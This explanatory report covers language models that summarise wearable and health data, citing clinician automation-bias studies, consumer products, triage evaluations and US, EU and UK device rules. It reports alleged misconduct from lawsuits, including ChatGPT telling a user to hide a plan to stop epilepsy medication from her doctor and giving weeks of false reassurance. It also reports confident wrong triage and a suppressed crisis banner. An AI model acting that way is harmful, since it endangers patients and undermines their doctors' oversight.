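Wrong advice can mislead even experienced doctors, so having a clinician review every narrative, as developers often propose, may not catch every error. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 breast X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested rating from an AI system, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% with correct suggestions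 to 19.8% with wrong ones, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

These radiologists could see the image and still often accepted the wrong rating. A clinician with only a narrative would be less likely to find an error. However, the suggestions were short ratings instead of prose, and the study had an unusually high share of errors. The problem is also not unique to AI. In another experiment that the paper describes, inaccurate advice made doctors less accurate whether it was labeled as coming from a human or an AI.

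*AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, even though the explanations contained significant errors. Sensor narratives carry a similar risk, since a convincing account of stress could make a clinician less likely to look for another cause.

One possible safeguard is to withhold predictions that are likely to be wrong. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with 259 clinicians making decisions about acute respiratory failure. Withholding inaccurate predictions reduced the harm overall, but it increased false negatives (missed problems) only among clinicians who had not used AI in their practice. Some clinicians may have taken the absence of a warning as reassurance. A narrative that leaves out an uncertain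 finding could have the same effect unless it says that the data were insufficient.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. Raters often considered the drafts as good as clinicians' own replies, but in live trials clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they sent. A good rating in a study is therefore weak evidence that clinicians will accept the text as written. The edits also do not show how many factual errors clinicians caught, because clinicians may have changed only the tone or length.

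None of these experiments gave clinicians a sensor narrative with a planted error, so the share they would catch is unknown.

### What each kind of rater can detect

A clinician who checks a narrative against the measurements spends some of the time that the summary was supposed to save. Cheaper reviews miss particular kinds of error:

| Rater and evidence | Can detect | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
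| Clinician with the narrative alone | Contradictions and medically implausible claims | Plausible false values and omitted events |
| Clinician with the patient's answers | Wrong or missing symptoms | Correct guesses that no measurement supports |
| Clinician with the measurements and tools to analyse them | Wrong values, misstated trends and omitted events | False statements about feelings that fit the data |
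| Model judge with a reference text | Differences from the reference | Errors in the reference and claims that no sensor could support |
| Model judge with a list of events from software | Omitted or misdescribed events on the list | Events that the software did not list |
| The wearer | False statements about their feelings or activities | Errors in measurements they cannot feel, such as blood pressure |

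## Reports from products in use

Anyone with a recent smartwatch can now have a language model describe their health data without joining a study. The evidence on how well these products work comes from company announcements, journalists, lawsuits and a few independent tests. Most of the tests used written descriptions of patients, so little of this evidence concerns sensor data.

### What the companies offer and what they publish

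In January 2026, OpenAI opened ChatGPT Health to a small group of users from a waiting list. They could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, which stores data from an Apple Watch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026), the product helps people "understand patterns over time" and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". On 23 July, OpenAI began releasing it to all adult users in the United States, including those on the free plan.

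The July version can also use connected data in ordinary conversations, with the user's permission. According to OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), the company made this change because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the dedicated space. Sleep and activity records can therefore influence an answer about meals or weekend plans. OpenAI also suggests using the product to summarise changes since the last appointment, or to explore how sleep and exercise relate to a person's routine.

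As evidence of quality, OpenAI cites HealthBench, a test in which physicians write the criteria for a good answer. Every GPT-5.6 model did better than GPT-5.5 on a harder version, HealthBench Professional. OpenAI also says physicians tested the product extensively with connected health data before the July release. Neither announcement gives the results of that testing or an error rate for statements about sensor data. A model could score higher on HealthBench by explaining blood tests more clearly and still misread a year of heart rate data.

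Google's health coach left public preview in May 2026, when the company renamed the Fitbit app Google Health. The coach uses Gemini to adapt fitness plans and answer questions, and Google says it can summarise uploaded medical records. Google's help page from the preview period, *Personal health coach built with Gemini*, warns that the coach "isn't intended to diagnose, treat, cure, or prevent any medical condition".

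Google checks its personal health coach for safety, helpfulness, accuracy, relevance and personalisation. Google Research's *How we are building the personal health coach* reports over 1 million human annotations in this work, but calculating an error rate would also require the number of annotations that identified a mistake. Android Authority's *Google Health Coach is officially here to replace generic fitness advice* (2026) reports a 15% improvement in sleep-stage accuracy. That improvement is in the software that estimates sleep, and a coach with better sleep data can still describe that data wrongly.

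WHOOP, which makes a fitness band, built its coach with OpenAI's technology and says the coach answers questions using the member's own data, data from other members and sports research. The company says its products are not medical devices. Its terms of use offer no warranty that the outputs are accurate, complete or truthful, according to a copy in ConductAtlas' *Provision record* (2026). The ring maker Oura also has a chatbot that personalises advice, according to The Verge Today's *Fitbits ai health coach reads medical records*.

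Anthropic lets paying users import data from Apple Health or Android's Health Connect into Claude. It has no separate version of Claude for health, and says that Claude can provide only general context for such data.

### A decade of Apple Watch data

Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, gave ChatGPT Health access to ten years of Apple Watch data in January 2026. The data included 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. He asked for a simple grade for his heart health, and later put similar questions to Claude. His column, republished as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), describes these results:

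| Chatbot and request | Data connected | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health, first request | Apple Health | F |
| ChatGPT Health, after adding records | Apple Health and medical records | D |
| ChatGPT Health, repeated requests | Apple Health and medical records | F to B |
| Claude, repeated requests | Apple Health | C to B− |

Fowler's doctor disagreed with the F grade. He thought Fowler's risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for an extra fitness test. Eric Topol, a cardiologist at the Scripps Research Institute, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless".

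Fowler's health had not changed between requests, so the swing from F to B reveals a problem even without a doctor's opinion. However, repeating a question can't show that a consistent answer is correct, because a chatbot could have answered F every time, and Fowler's doctor thought F was wrong.

ChatGPT based much of its low grade on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. The watch only estimates this, as a proper measurement requires a treadmill and a mask. Independent researchers have found that Apple's estimates can be an average of 13% too low, so someone with a true value of 40 might see about 35. ChatGPT also emphasised heart rate variability, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main basis for a judgement. It gave these measures more weight than Fowler's blood pressure and cholesterol, although it had access to both.

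ChatGPT advised Fowler to talk to his doctor about a "notable increase" in his resting heart rate. When he later asked for a chart of it, he saw big swings whenever he had bought a new watch. Fowler did not establish whether a new watch caused the increase, but ChatGPT had not warned him that it might have.

ChatGPT also lost track of his age, his sex and some recent vital signs from one conversation to the next. Age and sex matter when interpreting VO2 max, because a value that is low for a man of 25 can be high for a woman of 65.

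OpenAI said it could not reproduce the swings in the grades. It said ChatGPT might weigh the connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that it was working on more stable answers before the wider release. Anthropic said chatbots' outputs naturally vary. In its July announcement, OpenAI did not report how often a repeated question now gets the same answer. It has changed its models since January, so Fowler's grades may not reflect the current product.

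Fowler got better results from narrow requests, such as asking for a plot of his data or how his activity changed after he had children. Those requests specify a calculation, whereas a letter grade for heart health has no agreed formula. Both chatbots graded his heart health, though they refused to estimate the age at which he might die.

Fowler's doctor also ordered a blood test that included lipoprotein(a), a risk factor for heart disease. Fowler points out that neither chatbot had suggested it. The MedCity News commentary *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* asks whether the test was necessary and whether the doctor ordered it partly to reassure him. If so, a chatbot's false alarm led to extra medical care.

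### A false pregnancy and two lawsuits

In July 2026, Amanda Caswell of Tom's Guide wrote that ChatGPT had congratulated her on probably being in the first trimester of pregnancy. She was in perimenopause, the years before periods stop, and her husband had had a vasectomy. Her article, *ChatGPT told me I was pregnant. It was dead wrong*, discusses the launch of Health in ChatGPT, so readers could take the error as a failure of the new product.

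ChatGPT based the claim on symptoms that Caswell had typed a week earlier: irregular cycles, night sweats, mood swings and exhaustion. She doesn't mention a connected watch or medical record, or say whether she had told ChatGPT her age or about the vasectomy. The symptoms fit more than one explanation, and ChatGPT chose one with too much confidence. The article includes no reply from OpenAI.

Ordinary software can produce a similar error. In *Apple Watch is telling me I'm pregnant*, a post on Apple's support forum, a user wrote that her watch's weekly summary suggested changing her goals as her pregnancy progressed, though she could find no pregnancy in her health records. The account is unverified, and a wrong setting could have triggered a fixed template without any language model involved.

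Two lawsuits against OpenAI allege much more serious harm:

- **A blood clot.** Scott Winters, a Florida pastor, asked ChatGPT about severe dizziness and pelvic pain. He alleges that it described his symptoms as "nothing dangerous" and advised him to stay in a recliner. Tom's Guide reports that he later needed intensive care for a clot in his lungs, which his doctors said the immobility had made worse. The false reassurance lasted for weeks, according to the lawsuit as described by Agarwal (2026), in *A Florida pastor asked ChatGPT if he was okay*.
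- **Epilepsy medication.** The parents of a 31-year-old software engineer from Seattle allege that she died after following ChatGPT's plan for stopping her medication. They say it told her to hide the plan from her doctor and to continue even when she had seizures. OpenAI replied that newer versions are better at recognising situations that need urgent attention, as Guetta (2026), in *אל תספרי לרופא* ("Don't tell the doctor"), reports.

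These are allegations, and neither report mentions sensor data. If true, they show that people may act on a chatbot's advice for weeks, even as their symptoms get worse.

### Can the chatbots recognise an emergency?

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested how ChatGPT Health judges how urgently someone needs care, using 60 written cases. Each case was run in 16 versions, with changes to details such as the patient's race or whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four answers, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department. Half the cases included measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results, but none included data from a connected watch.

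ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%), advising care within 24 to 48 hours. The 64 responses covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). In a separate set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, it did not recommend too little urgency in any of 128 responses. It recommended too much care in 83 of 128 responses to cases that patients could manage at home.

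Adding measurements raised accuracy from 54.6% to 77.9% overall, and greatly reduced unnecessary advice to see a doctor. They were less helpful in emergencies. The next table shows how many responses recommended too little urgency:

| Emergency | Symptoms only | Symptoms and measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |

When given only the symptoms, ChatGPT Health sent every patient with ketoacidosis to the emergency department. When also given laboratory results that pointed to the condition, it failed to do so five times. One of its explanations described acceptable potassium and creatinine levels as "reassuring". The overall effect of measurements in emergencies was not statistically significant, and each row of the table covers versions of a single scenario.

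Normal results had a larger effect in a case about suicidal thoughts. The fictional patient, aged 27, had thought about taking a lot of pills. When the case described only symptoms, ChatGPT Health displayed a banner with a crisis line in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood results, it displayed the banner in none. Neither normal blood results nor a normal heart rate makes suicidal thoughts less dangerous. The study did not test whether connected watch data would also suppress the banner.

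OpenAI objected to the method. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". The prompts banned clarifying questions and required a single-letter answer, whereas a real user can have a longer conversation.

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues investigated this objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), using other models because ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region. In an asthma case of their own, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 responses when it had to choose a letter, but in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. GPT-5.2 improved from 4 of 25 to 25 of 25.

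The researchers then gave six models the original study's cases and got the opposite result. On the four emergency cases, the models understated the urgency 17% of the time with the original format and 50% of the time when they answered patient-style messages in free text. All the free-text errors were advice to get care the same day, which was scored as "24 to 48 hours". Many answers also told the patient to go to hospital if a further check gave a worrying result.

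OpenAI is therefore right that the format matters, but a more natural format does not reliably improve the score. The 52% figure is best read as evidence that ChatGPT Health can miss two particular emergencies, but it is a poor estimate of how often the product misses emergencies in general.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested newer models on written questions about breathing problems and found fewer such errors. ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 4.7% of responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 9.3% and Grok 4.1 in 13.3%. For high-risk questions, the rates were 8%, 16% and 22%. These questions differed from those in the ChatGPT Health study, so the figures don't measure how much the product has improved.

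A chatbot's stated confidence gives users little warning of a mistake. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), researchers asked chatbots to assess 112 written psychiatric cases and rate their own confidence. The chatbots reported high confidence in 95.6% of responses, including all 23 that underestimated an emergency.

### Alarm, reassurance and benefit

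A wrong answer can cause needless alarm or false comfort. Fowler wrote that he "freaked out" at his F and went for a run. Topol warned that such grades could also falsely reassure unhealthy people. A chatbot whose grade varies between F and B can have either effect, depending on when the person asks.

Accurate text can also upset people. The home-monitoring summaries upset an older woman because their wording gave her the impression that she did nothing all day.

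The Eve Appeal's *ChatGPT missing gynaecological cancers when asked about 'red-flag' symptoms* reports a survey in which 9% of women who had experienced gynaecological problems had typed questions about them to an AI system. Of those who had asked, 24% felt reassured that they didn't need to worry, and 28% felt encouraged to see a doctor. These percentages don't show how many of the reassured women had a condition that needed treatment, so the 24% can't be read as a rate of false reassurance.

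Users also report benefits. In OpenAI's July announcement, a user named Blake says ChatGPT turned his scattered medical history into a clear timeline and summaries he could share with a physical therapist. OpenAI chose this example to promote the product, but the task suits a language model, and a therapist can check the result with the patient. In TechRadar's *We almost let my dad sleep through a stroke*, a family credits ChatGPT with getting them to act in time. Their account is consistent with ChatGPT Health's good results on textbook emergencies.

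Ramaswamy and colleagues cite controlled studies in which members of the public left out symptoms or misapplied advice, even when the chatbot's guidance was right. A test that gives the model a complete written case and scores only its answer will miss both problems.

### Why these reports cannot give an error rate

Fowler's test shows that ChatGPT Health could give conflicting grades from the same data, but not how many users had the same experience. To calculate a failure rate, researchers need the number of failures and the number of answers in which a failure could have occurred.

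OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. If one in a million of them received a dangerous answer, that would be 300 people a week, or 300,000 if it were one in a thousand. A few lawsuits and news stories could occur at either rate. Most of those people may have typed a question without connecting any sensor data, and OpenAI's announcements don't include the number of users who have connected a watch.

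Published cases are not a random sample, because journalists look for striking failures and companies quote satisfied customers. Errors that users don't notice also go unreported. Fowler found the conflicting grades because he repeated his question, and he could show the analysis to two doctors. Another user may never notice that a summary left out an hour of fast heartbeat overnight.

Incident databases can also include entries in which no patient was harmed, so counting entries can overstate harm. OECD's *Study Finds ChatGPT Health AI Fails in Emergency Medical Triage* (2026) is one such entry. It records the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues. Its AI-generated summary says that the product failed to recommend emergency care "in over half of serious cases", but does not mention that this figure came from repeated versions of four written cases.

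Companies could settle the question by publishing a few figures for each version of their product:

- the number of answers that used connected sensor data
- the share of a random sample of those answers that contained a misstated trend, an omission, an invented finding or an unsupported explanation, with serious errors reported separately
- how often the same question about the same data received a substantially different answer
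- how often the product raised an alarm or gave reassurance, and what doctors later found
- the number of complaints and confirmed injuries, and how the company collected them

Reviewers could check a fairly small sample of answers. If they compared 3,000 randomly chosen answers with the original records and found no serious errors, they could be about 95% confident that the serious error rate was below 0.1%. Even with a rate below that limit, a product that gave 10 million answers a week could still make up to 10,000 serious errors a week.

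Reviewers would need permission to read people's health records. Google has already obtained such permission from users, on a smaller scale, to evaluate its coaching model. Volunteers may wear their devices more regularly than other customers, so a company would also need to report how much data was missing in the sample and across all its users.

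## Medical-device and AI rules that apply

Companies that sell health summaries usually tell users not to rely on them for diagnosis. In the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom, whether software counts as a medical device depends mainly on what its maker intends it to do. A single sentence on the screen can therefore make a product subject to full medical-device rules when it would otherwise have almost no oversight.

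Suppose a watch records a short night after two weeks of poor sleep. The table shows how the rules would probably apply to three sentences that a language model might write about this data. No regulator has ruled on these exact sentences.

| Sentence | US, shown to the wearer | US, shown to a clinician | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You slept 5.2 hours" | Wellness product | Probably not a device | Not a device if sold for wellbeing |
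| "Your sleep pattern is consistent with depression" | Medical device | Probably a medical device | Medical device, class IIa or higher |
| "Raise this with your doctor today" | Unclear, and softer wording could keep it a wellness product | Medical device if it becomes an urgent alert about a patient | Probably a medical device if the software looks for signs of illness |

### What a wellness product may tell its user

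In 2016, the US Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle from the legal definition of a medical device, if the software is unrelated to diagnosing or treating disease. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, revised its interpretation of this exclusion on 6 January 2026. The FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers products that are intended by their makers only for general wellness and pose a low risk. The FDA does not intend to check whether these products are devices or whether they meet device rules. The guidance is not binding, and wellness status is not evidence that a product is safe or works.

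The sleep figure fits this policy easily. The FDA treats tracking sleep trends as a wellness use and allows non-invasive products to show "values, ranges, trends, baselines, or longitudinal summaries" and relate them to sleep, stress or recovery. The law firm Orrick's *FDA Eases Oversight for AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support Software and Wearables* (2026) concludes that companies can add insights written by generative AI if their marketing and labelling make only wellness claims.

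The policy does little to ensure that such a summary matches the data. A company must validate any value that resembles one used in clinics, such as a blood pressure reading, but the FDA does not require similar validation for the text around it. If a model wrote that resting heart rate had fallen when it had risen, the sentence would still name no disease. The FDA acknowledges inaccuracy as a risk of exercise-tracking software, but considers the risk low when the company makes no medical claims.

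The depression sentence falls outside the policy because it links the wearer's data to a disease, and replacing "shows" with "is consistent with" would not change that. The FDA does allow some general statements about illness, such as that software that tracks sleep, work and exercise "may help living well with anxiety". That claim is about a healthy lifestyle, whereas "your sleep pattern is consistent with depression" is a finding about one person. The boundary is not entirely clear, because elsewhere in the same guidance the FDA excludes any product that refers to a specific disease.

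The advice to see a doctor is harder to classify. A wellness product may tell users that an evaluation by a professional may be helpful when a reading is outside the range for wellness use, on four conditions. The notification must not:

- name a disease or medical condition
- describe the reading as abnormal, pathological or diagnostic
- include clinical thresholds, diagnoses or treatment recommendations
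- form part of ongoing alerts or monitoring to manage a disease

"Raise this with your doctor today" meets these conditions if it appears on its own. But the FDA also excludes prompts that recommend a specific clinical action, and seeing a doctor the same day could count as such an action.

These conditions can make a summary less informative. If someone's heart rate stayed above 90 for an hour at rest, a wellness product could report the range and suggest an evaluation, but could not call the reading abnormal. Shukla and colleagues' scoring method would count leaving that out as an omission.

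### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In its *Warning Letter* (2025), dated 14 July, the FDA told WHOOP that it was selling, without authorisation, a feature that estimates the wearer's blood pressure each morning. WHOOP argued that the feature was intended for wellness, not diagnosis.

The FDA rejected this argument, according to the full letter reprinted in SGB Online's *Whoop Gets a Win for BPI Feature*. It considered a blood pressure estimate "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure. It also cited the design, which placed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge. The FDA found that WHOOP's disclaimers did not outweigh that design, and it had evidence that people were using the feature to monitor hypertension. The same reasoning could apply to a chatbot that carries a "not for diagnosis" notice but regularly tells users which disease their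 data suggest.

Less than six months later, the revised wellness guidance gave a wrist-worn product that reports blood pressure as an example of a wellness product, provided the maker has validated the values and makes no medical claims. WHOOP changed its feature and labelling. In its *Closeout Letter* (2026), dated 17 June, the FDA told the company that it did not intend to enforce the device requirements against the modified version. That decision covers only this feature. Congress had not changed the law in the meantime, so the FDA could move the boundary again by revising the guidance.

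### Summaries written for clinicians

A separate exemption covers some software for health professionals. The current version of the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) dates from 29 January and makes a minor correction to one issued on 6 January. Software is outside the definition of a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals or patterns from medical measuring equipment.
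2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or test results.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for its recommendations independently.

The exemption does not cover software that gives recommendations to patients or caregivers. Such software meets the definition of a device, although the FDA may still choose not to enforce device requirements for it under the wellness policy or another policy.

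The criterion on signals matters most for sensor data. The FDA (2026) defines a pattern as multiple, sequential or repeated measurements of a signal, and usually treats a single reading as medical information. It accepts that there is a continuum between the two. Its examples show the effect of how often a device takes measurements:

| Data | What the software does | FDA's classification |
|---|---|---|
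| Average daily steps of a patient with chronic lung disease | Lists follow-up options | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis |
| Daily heart rate, oxygen level and blood pressure | Predicts hospitalisation for heart failure | Device, because the output is specific and time-critical |
| Hourly heart rate and oxygen level | Alerts a clinician that a patient is deteriorating | Device, because it analyses a pattern and the output is specific and time-critical |
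| Five consecutive intervals between heartbeats | Identifies a possible irregular rhythm and recommends follow-up tests | Device, because it analyses a pattern and gives a specific output |

A nightly sleep total resembles the step count. LENS, which uses a heart rate reading every ten seconds, is closer to the examples that analyse patterns. It is not certain that tracker data counts as a signal, because the FDA's definition covers measurements made for a medical purpose and activity trackers sold for wellness are not medical devices. But a developer who uses tracker data to identify depression has given the data a medical purpose.

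This criterion could encourage developers to give a model daily averages instead of detailed readings. Averages are less likely to count as a pattern, so using them could help a product avoid device rules, but they also make omissions more likely.

"Your sleep pattern is consistent with depression" may also fail the criterion on professional judgement, because it gives the clinician only one diagnostic answer. The FDA does not intend to enforce the rules against software that offers a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Poor sleep has many possible causes, so that exception is unlikely to apply. A summary that reported the change in sleep and listed mood, illness, medication and shift work as subjects to ask about would be more likely to fall outside the rules.

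To let clinicians review the basis for a software recommendation, the FDA advises developers to identify the input data, explain in plain language how they built and validated the software, and report missing or unexpected values. In the FDA's step-count example, the software also warns about days without data and large day-to-day variation. These practices are useful for any written description of sensor data.

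The FDA classifies one mammogram follow-up tool as a device partly because clinicians cannot see which variables most influenced its recommendations. A language model's written explanation may not reveal which variables most influenced its output either. A statement about guilt based on watch data gives the clinician no measurement to review.

The FDA also excludes time-critical software from the exemption because clinicians may have too little time to check its output. The agency cites automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion.

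The FDA's revised guidance on clinical decision support software mentions AI only in passing. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, notes that the FDA again left out decision support for consumers and patients, who are the main users of health chatbots.

### Mental-health devices and the closest authorised product

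On 6 November 2025, an FDA advisory committee discussed generative AI devices for mental health. It considered a fictional prescription chatbot that treats adults with major depression, then versions that diagnose people without a clinician. The meeting did not focus on widely available chatbots, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025).

The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) records support for wider access to therapy and for devices that could use physical activity data. The committee also warned of invented statements and missed cues. It wanted a clinician to check for medical conditions that could explain a patient's symptoms before prescribing the device. For devices that diagnose and treat without a clinician, it wanted long, high-quality trials by independent researchers. It also advised counting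 false negatives, which for a symptom narrative would include failing to report thoughts of self-harm.

The FDA committee's views are non-binding advice. The FDA does not regulate most AI mental-health tools, according to agency material described in Becker's Behavioral Health's *FDA panel reviews AI tools for mental health use*.

No FDA-authorised device appears to write open-ended accounts of a person's health or mood from sensor data. The closest is UpDoc, an app that helps people with type 2 diabetes follow an insulin plan. The FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025. According to the law firm McGuireWoods, the company describes it as the first cleared medical software with patient-facing language models.

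UpDoc, an app cleared by the FDA, lets patients talk or type and can receive readings from a continuous glucose monitor. But it calculates insulin instructions from rules that a clinician has set, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*. The summary does not mention a language model. It lists clinical studies as "not applicable" and relies on software testing and studies of whether people could use the app safely. The clearance is therefore not a precedent for a model that interprets a month of heart rate data on its own.

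Hall (2026) reports in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation* that the FDA has granted this designation to a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. The designation gives a developer priority review and more contact with the agency, but does not authorise the product.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and invited comments until 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. Formal rules could be months or years away, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

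The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices proposes judging risk by how strongly the software directs someone towards an action and how much harm a wrong answer could cause. The consultancy Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives examples from it. A cardiovascular risk score only informs the user, whereas a message urging someone to seek emergency care directs them to act. Adding "talk to your doctor" to a directive answer does not make it less directive.

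Under this approach, the depression sentence resembles the risk score, while "raise this with your doctor today" is more directive even though it names no disease. Under the wellness guidance, however, there is a clearer reason to regulate the depression sentence, because it names a disease.

The FDA would also consider how a whole conversation is likely to develop. This matters for chatbots because a user who sees "you slept 5.2 hours" can ask "could that be depression?" and receive a medical answer in the next message. The agency would also count unnecessary alarm as harm, so a product could not score well on safety by telling every user to go to hospital.

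The proposal does not settle which functions count as devices in the first place. Covington identifies this as a critical question for many developers.

### State laws that reach summaries

Covington's *FDA to Convene Advisory Committee Meeting on GenAI Mental Health Devices* (2025) notes that several states, including Illinois, have acted on AI in mental health. The Illinois law, passed in August 2025, applies to some summaries of sensor data. It prohibits licensed therapists from using AI to detect emotions or mental states. They may use it to help keep client records, and to look for trends in anonymised data if a professional reviews the results.

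A therapist in Illinois could therefore face more legal risk from using a summary that infers low mood from a patient's watch data than from using one that lists hours of sleep. This restriction applies to the therapist's use of the software, whatever the software's FDA status.

### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its maker intends for diagnosing, monitoring, predicting or treating disease, among other medical purposes. It does not cover lifestyle and wellbeing software, so an app that only reports "you slept 5.2 hours" would usually not count as a medical device.

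Rule 11 of the regulation sets the risk class for medical software. Software that provides information for diagnostic or treatment decisions is in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if a decision based on it could cause someone's health to deteriorate seriously, and in class III if the decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that produced the depression sentence would be in class IIa at least. The manufacturer might have to justify not choosing a higher class if a wrong answer could delay care for someone at risk of suicide.

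If software searches sensor data for signs of illness and shows "Raise this with your doctor today" when it finds them, it is probably a medical device. The message contains no diagnosis, but its purpose still matters. An app that shows the same message to every user who asks about sleep has a weaker connection to diagnosis.

The EU has no equivalent of the American exemption for software that lets a clinician review the basis for its recommendations. Showing a doctor the underlying measurements may make a product safer, but Rule 11 still applies. Products in class IIa or above need approval from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks whether they meet the rules.

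An AI system that is a medical device also counts as high-risk under the AI Act if it needs a notified body's approval. Its provider must manage risks throughout the product's life, control the quality of training data, keep logs, document the system and design it for human oversight. The system must also be accurate and secure enough for its purpose.

These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until August 2028 at the latest, and the EU amended the Act in 2026. Manufacturers can find the binding date in the amended text, but many older guides still give the original timetable. In December 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the Medical Device Regulation, including to Rule 11.

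Some wellness products could fall under the AI Act without being medical devices. The Act has rules for systems that infer emotions from biometric data, and an app that tells a user "you felt stressed" based on their pulse could be one of these. The Act bans emotion inference in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The same wellbeing app could therefore be subject to a stricter rule when an employer gives it to staff than when someone buys it for personal use.

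### The United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance in February 2025 on when digital mental-health technology counts as a medical device. This depends on the product's intended purpose and what its software does. A sleep diary for general wellbeing would normally be outside the rules, but software that uses sleep data to identify depression would be a medical device.

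British law still follows older European rules that place much medical software in class I, the lowest risk class. Makers of most class I devices can declare for themselves that their devices meet the requirements. The same sentence about depression could therefore get less independent checking in Britain than in the EU, although the MHRA has planned to move more software into higher classes.

The MHRA also runs the AI Airlock, a programme in which developers and regulators test how existing rules work for AI medical devices. It lets them study problems such as invented statements before a product reaches the market. Taking part does not authorise a product.

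### Arguments for lighter and stricter rules

Supporters of lighter rules emphasise access and the drawbacks of delay. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that when the FDA revised its two guidances in January 2026, then commissioner Marty Makary said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". The agency made the changes without first seeking public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size. WHOOP's chief executive, Will Ahmed, argued that "people should have access to safe, science-backed wellness information about their health."

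Innolitics argues instead that a study before launch tests only one version of a product and can bankrupt a small company. It favors less evidence before launch and continuous monitoring afterwards. The firm sells regulatory services to these companies, but its point about versions is sound, because a model update can change a product's output after a trial has ended. Monitoring can catch such changes only if someone compares the new text with the sensor data.

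The FDA made a strong case for stricter rules in its warning to WHOOP. A falsely low blood pressure estimate could reassure someone whose blood pressure is high, and a doctor who later measured a high value might blame it on nerves. The person could then go untreated and have a stroke or heart attack. High blood pressure often has no symptoms, so the wearer may have no other reason to question the estimate.

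The case for light rules is strongest for a sentence like "you slept 5.2 hours", which the wearer can compare with their memory of the night. It is weaker for reassurance about something the wearer cannot feel. "Your heart rate stayed in its usual range all night" names no disease and gives no medical advice, so it could qualify as wellness text. But if the model missed an hour of fast heartbeat, the sentence could cause the kind of false reassurance the FDA warned about.

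## The evidence needed before clinical use

Device law determines whether anyone must check a product before sale, but it does not limit how many false statements a health narrative may contain. No published standard appears to set such a limit for narratives written from sensor data either. Existing safety standards, studies of clinical AI and pilot programmes supply many of the parts needed for such a standard. The remaining parts are proposals that still need testing.

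### Intended use and the worst plausible error

A safety assessment begins by stating precisely who will read the text and what they will decide. For example, a psychiatrist might read a one-page summary of four weeks of watch data before a routine appointment with a patient already in treatment for depression. That use is specific enough to test, whereas "helps people understand their health" is too vague. Evidence for the psychiatrist's use would not cover screening the public or raising emergency alerts.

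Makers of medical devices commonly follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risks. In outline, the maker has to:

1. State the intended use and any misuse it can foresee.
2. List the hazards and the events by which each could hurt someone.
3. Estimate each risk from the probability of harm and its severity.
4. Compare the risk with limits chosen in advance.
5. Reduce the risk, preferably by changing the design, with warnings as the last resort.
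6. Judge the remaining risk and keep collecting evidence after release.

If a language model's summary omits an hour of fast heartbeat at rest, a clinician who relies on it may not order an electrocardiogram, and an abnormal rhythm could go untreated. A warning to "check the original data" helps only if a busy reader follows it. A better design would have ordinary software insert every such event into the text, whatever the language model writes. ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, lets each manufacturer set its own limits for acceptable risk, so two companies can both follow it and tolerate very different error rates.

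The table ranks errors in sensor narratives on the five-level harm scale that Asgari and colleagues adapted from device certification. These rankings are proposals that clinicians would need to confirm for a particular product.
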